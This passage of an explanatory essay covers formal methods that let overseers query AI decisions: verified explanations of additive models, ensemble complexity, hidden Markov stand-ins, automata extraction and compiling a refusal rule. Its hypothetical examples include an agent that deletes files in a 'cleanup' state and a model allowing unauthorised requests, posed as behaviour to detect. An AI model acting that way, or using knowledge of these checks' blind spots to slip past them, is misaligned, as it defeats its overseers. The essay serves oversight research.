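The drawback of additive models is that inputs cannot interact before the addition. For example, no additive model can compute whether exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is true. Neural additive models have been competitive on tables of medical or financial data, where this limitation may not matter much, but language depends heavily on combinations of words.

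### Finding the smallest reason

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision while the others vary within a stated region. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. It bounds how far each input could push the total towards the threshold, and tightens the bounds until it can rank the inputs.
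2. It uses binary search to find how many of the highest-ranked inputs have to stay fixed.

When the small model executes an authorised, harmless, confirmed action in a monitored session, the total is 3, so it can fall by 1 without changing the decision. Changing A would lower the total by 3, changing either C or D would lower it by 1, and changing M would not affect it. M and either C or D, but not both, can therefore vary, which leaves a reason with two inputs, A and whichever of C and D stays fixed.

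The first stage checks only the small networks for single inputs, and the second needs about ten checks of the whole model for 1,000 inputs. The usual greedy method checks the whole model once per input and may still miss the smallest reason. On a breast cancer dataset, the new algorithm took 36 seconds to find reasons with an average of 4.0 inputs, while two versions of the greedy method took about 635 seconds and found reasons with over 16. On one credit dataset, the new algorithm was slower than both versions (318 seconds against 146 and 250), but its reasons were much smaller.

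People usually interpret these models by plotting each function at a sample of points. When the researchers replaced the verifier with 1,000 sampled points, each explanation took only 5 to 7 seconds. But the verifier could confirm only 31% of these explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the other.

### Combining simple models

Developers often improve accuracy by letting several simple models vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un)Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that the number of models affects interpretability more than their size does, and that ensembles of decision trees behave very differently from ensembles of linear models.

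With a fixed number of trees, an algorithm can check sufficient reasons, find the smallest change and count completions in polynomial time. Each input ends at one leaf in every tree, so the algorithm can go through the combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees of 100 leaves give a million combinations, while 100 trees of 8 leaves give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a few deep trees are easier to query than many shallow ones.

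These questions can be hard even with only two linear models. Suppose one outputs yes when a weighted sum is at least 1,000 and the other when the same sum is at most 1,000. Both output yes only if the sum is exactly 1,000, and deciding whether any numbers in a list add up to an exact target is NP-complete. An overseer who can easily query each model separately may therefore be unable to query the two together.

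### Stand-ins that calculate probabilities

None of these restrictions has produced a language model that an overseer can query about all prompts. One alternative is to fit a simpler model, such as a hidden Markov model, to text that the language model writes. A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, it outputs a token with probabilities that depend on its current state, then moves at random to its next state.

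Suppose a stand-in for an agent has two states, "normal" and "cleanup". It deletes a file in 1% of normal steps and 50% of cleanup steps. After a normal step it moves to cleanup 10% of the time, and after a cleanup step it moves back half the time. To find the probability of a deletion within three steps, an algorithm tracks the probability of being in each state with no deletion so far. Starting from normal, the chance of no deletion is 86.7%, so the chance of at least one is 13.3%. A thousand steps would take a few thousand multiplications, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of deletions and other actions.

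A hidden Markov model is a special case of a probabilistic circuit. These circuits replace "or" with weighted sums and decomposable "and" with products, so an algorithm can again add up many cases in one pass. But finding the most likely text that breaks a rule is NP-hard in general, because different sequences of hidden states can produce the same text. Asking whether a text is possible is rarely useful, since fitted models usually give every text a positive probability.

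In 2023, Honghua Zhang and colleagues used such a stand-in to control a language model in a system called GeLaTo. The system multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next token by the stand-in's estimate of the chance that the finished text will meet a constraint, such as containing certain words. A successor, Ctrl-G, accepts any constraint that a finite automaton can check. If the stand-in gives a token zero chance of leading to a text that meets the constraint, the system never chooses it. The finished text is therefore certain to meet the constraint, even if the stand-in imitates the language model badly.

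This guarantee covers the combined system. The stand-in's estimate of how often the language model would break the rule on its own has no such guarantee, and it can be badly wrong for behaviour that barely appears in the text used to fit the stand-in.

### Automata and programs

A finite automaton reads a text one token at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the text at the end. It supports nearly every query in the knowledge compilation map. Polynomial-time algorithms can check whether it accepts any text, count the texts of a given length that it accepts, and test whether it accepts every text that another automaton accepts.

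Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted automata from recurrent networks in 2018 using a classic learning algorithm. The algorithm runs the network on chosen texts, builds an automaton that fits the outputs, then searches for a text on which the two disagree and repeats. It would end with an exact copy if there were always a way to determine whether such a text exists. This is hard for a neural network, so the search may stop too early and produce an automaton that only approximates the network. Some simple rules also need huge automata. For example, checking whether the twentieth token from the end is a particular word takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million.

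Programs can be more compact. Tracr compiles programs written in a language called RASP into transformer weights, and Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained restricted transformers that convert directly into readable programs. In both cases the program describes the model exactly, though the restricted models have handled mainly small tasks. Programs can compute any Boolean circuit, as networks can, so they are no easier to query in general.

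### Compiling only the decision

A mixed design would leave most of the model as a neural network and compile only the step from a few named features to a decision. For the small model, the compiled part could be the rule "execute if A is true and h is inactive". The neural part would still compute whether h is active on each input.

In the best-known example of DeepProbLog, published in 2018, a neural network reads two handwritten digits and a logic program adds them. A compiler turns the program into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which can be used to calculate the probability of each sum exactly. The developers wrote that program themselves, and extracting one from a trained language model is harder. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to stand in for the original on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as refusal or deception, with bridges that translate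 between the two models' activations. This would isolate the relevant part of the computation, but someone would still have to turn it into a formula.

Suppose an overseer wants to compile a language model's decision to refuse, using 20 features. The overseer could choose a threshold for each feature so that it counts as either on or off, force the features to each of the 1,048,576 combinations, and record whether the model refuses. The overseer could then remove the combinations that no input produces and compile the resulting table. Thresholds can lose information, because the strength of some features that Gao and colleagues found is meaningful, such as when it indicates how deeply a list is nested.

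The table may also depend on the prompt, because forcing 20 features leaves the rest of the model's activity unchanged, so the overseer has to test the rule on many prompts. Errors in the features and the rule can add up. If at least one feature is wrong on 1% of requests, and the rule disagrees with the model on another 0.5%, answers about the original concepts may be wrong for up to 1.5% of requests.

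If the rule were compiled, the overseer could determine exactly whether the rule ever allows a request when the "unauthorised" feature is active. But they would still not know whether every unauthorised request activates that feature, because that depends on the neural part, which is as hard to check as before.

Developers could remove one source of error by training the model so that its decision can depend only on the named features, a design called a concept bottleneck. The compiled rule can then match the decision step exactly, but the model can no longer use anything the features leave out. In a model without a bottleneck, an overseer can look for missing information by holding the 20 features fixed and replacing the rest of the activity with values from other prompts. If the decision changes, it depends on something the compiled rule omits.
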